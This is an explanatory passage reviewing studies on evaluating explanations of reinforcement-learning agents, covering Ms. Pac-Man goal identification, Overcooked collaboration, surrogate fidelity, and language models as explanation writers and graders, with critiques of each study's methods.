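Towers and colleagues trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and then ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as fast as possible. Each of 100 participants saw game states with an explanation of the agent's decision and chose which of the four goals the agent had. They answered four questions for each of four explanation methods, in random order, and then rated each method out of 5.

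| Explanation | Accuracy | Ease of identifying the goal | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent acting in a similar state | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the next-action sentence almost as well as the video, but their accuracy with it was little better than guessing. The reward forecast came second in accuracy and last in both ratings. Most of its success came from the agent that tried to lose a life, whose goal people identified 50.5% of the time. This was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign. On the other three goals, accuracy averaged about 30%.

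When participants saw the saliency map, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people think matter for a goal differ from the ones networks use. If so, a map could describe the network accurately and still mislead its readers.

People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether their answers were right. In the published counts, people felt confident or very confident about 859 of their 1,600 answers, and 38% of those were right, compared with 31% of the rest. Towers and colleagues also report that accuracy fell as confidence rose for the next-action sentence, but that trend depends on the extremes of the confidence scale. Only nine answers were "very unconfident", and accuracy stayed between 28% and 30% across the three middle levels.

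The video's lead doesn't show that it best explains how the agent decides, because someone who watches an agent chase ghosts can work out its goal without knowing anything about its network. The test also suits methods that describe the future, while the saliency map and the next-action sentence cover a single decision. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the descriptions confusing, that four questions per method is few, and that the survey had no attention checks.

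### Working with the agent

In Overcooked-AI, a person and an agent share a kitchen and cook soup under a time limit. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) used an agent that first selects a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and then chooses its movements. Fourteen people played without explanations, fourteen with text explanations that named the subtask, and ten with the same kind of explanations in speech.

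Teams with explanations scored 114 on average and teams without scored 125, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.14). The gap is about half a standard deviation, so by the rule of thumb a study would need about 62 people per group to detect it reliably.

Scores rose faster with explanations, by 9.3 points per session compared with 4.6 (p = 0.09). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may speed up adaptation to the agent. But the averages and slopes imply that the explanation groups rose from about 100 to 128 over four sessions, while the control group rose from about 118 to 132. The explanation groups could have improved faster just because they started lower.

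The only robust effect was that people who heard the explanations felt less bonded with the agent. They rated their bond at 3.2 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.3 for people given text and 4.7 for those given no explanation. The agent reconsiders its subtask at every time step, so it could announce one and then switch to another. Each announcement was true when the agent made it, but misleading to a partner who planned around it. Text may have lowered the ratings less partly because some people didn't notice it.

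Fernandes and Sardinha also describe an earlier Minecraft experiment in which simple status messages helped novices but explanations made experts perform worse. A study that reports only the overall average could miss both effects.

### False stories that work and true ones that fail

A false explanation can help people predict an agent. For example, people could have used "the agent follows the ball" to predict the Pong agents well until the opponent stood still. A simple false explanation may even do better than the true one in a prediction test, because people make fewer mistakes when they apply it.

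A correct explanation may be too long or technical for people to use. An exact list of how each of the 6,912 numbers in a MicroRTS observation affects the agent's next action would have perfect fidelity, but few people could use it to predict what the agent would do.

When researchers test people on a surrogate model, high scores can show that the model is readable without showing that it is faithful to the agent. Qian and Zhao showed 30 people with training in reinforcement learning a decision tree that imitates a Ms. Pac-Man agent, and asked them to work out the action in four trials. They scored the answers against the tree's output instead of the agent's action, so someone could get every answer right and still be wrong about the agent wherever the tree differs from it. Scoring the same answers against both would show how much of the error comes from the reader and how much from the tree.

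If people perform better when given an explanation, that is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful to the agent, unless the test includes states where the true explanation and a plausible false one imply different actions.

### Language models as writers and graders

User studies are slow, so some researchers now ask language models to write explanations and grade them. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) tested both uses on CartPole and Lunar Lander in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*. Each model received a state, the agent's action, feature weights from Integrated Gradients and a description of the game, and had to explain the action in words.

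Human experts scored each text from 0 to 2 on soundness (whether it gets the game's mechanics right and connects the action to the agent's goal) and on fidelity (whether it mentions the features with the largest weights). In Lunar Lander, GPT-4o averaged 1.05 for soundness with a simple prompt, while the reasoning model o1-preview scored 2. Fine-tuning a small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, on 500 checked examples per game raised its score from 0.48 to 1.90.

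Three language models then graded 198 of the Lunar Lander texts by majority vote. Their soundness grades matched the experts' 76.3% of the time, but a grader that always gave full marks would have matched 74.7%, because the experts gave full marks to 148 of the texts. The models caught 25 of the 38 unsound explanations and correctly graded only 1 of the 12 borderline ones. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity, although the abstract gives 0.77.

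When the researchers planted more errors, the graders caught 76 of 95 unsound texts. The graders tended to overlook vague passages in fluent, partly correct texts, and sometimes marked a text down for wording that differed from the prompt. Current models are much stronger than these graders and probably have lower error rates.

A stronger grader would still be limited by the scoring rules. The fidelity score compares the text with the feature weights, so a text that accurately repeats wrong weights gets full marks. The soundness score gives 0 to any explanation that contradicts the agent's goal, such as "the agent pushes left to move away from the pad". If a faulty agent really does steer away from the pad, the true explanation scores 0. Language models can check thousands of texts for misread weights and misstated game rules, but someone must validate the weights separately.

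Using a language model in place of the human reader creates a different problem, because the model may be able to predict the outputs without the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, with and without explanations. On several datasets, the language models were right more than 70% of the time with no explanations or examples, and explanations usually added little. The models seemed mostly to solve the classification task themselves.

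Replacing the class names with labels, so that "surgeon" became "Class_0", did not fix this. The best-scoring "explanation" was then one that only revealed which name belonged to which label. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a baseline and testing more cases that the classifier gets wrong. For a game-playing agent, this would mean testing more of its bad moves, since a language model that knows Pac-Man could predict the good ones without reading the explanation.
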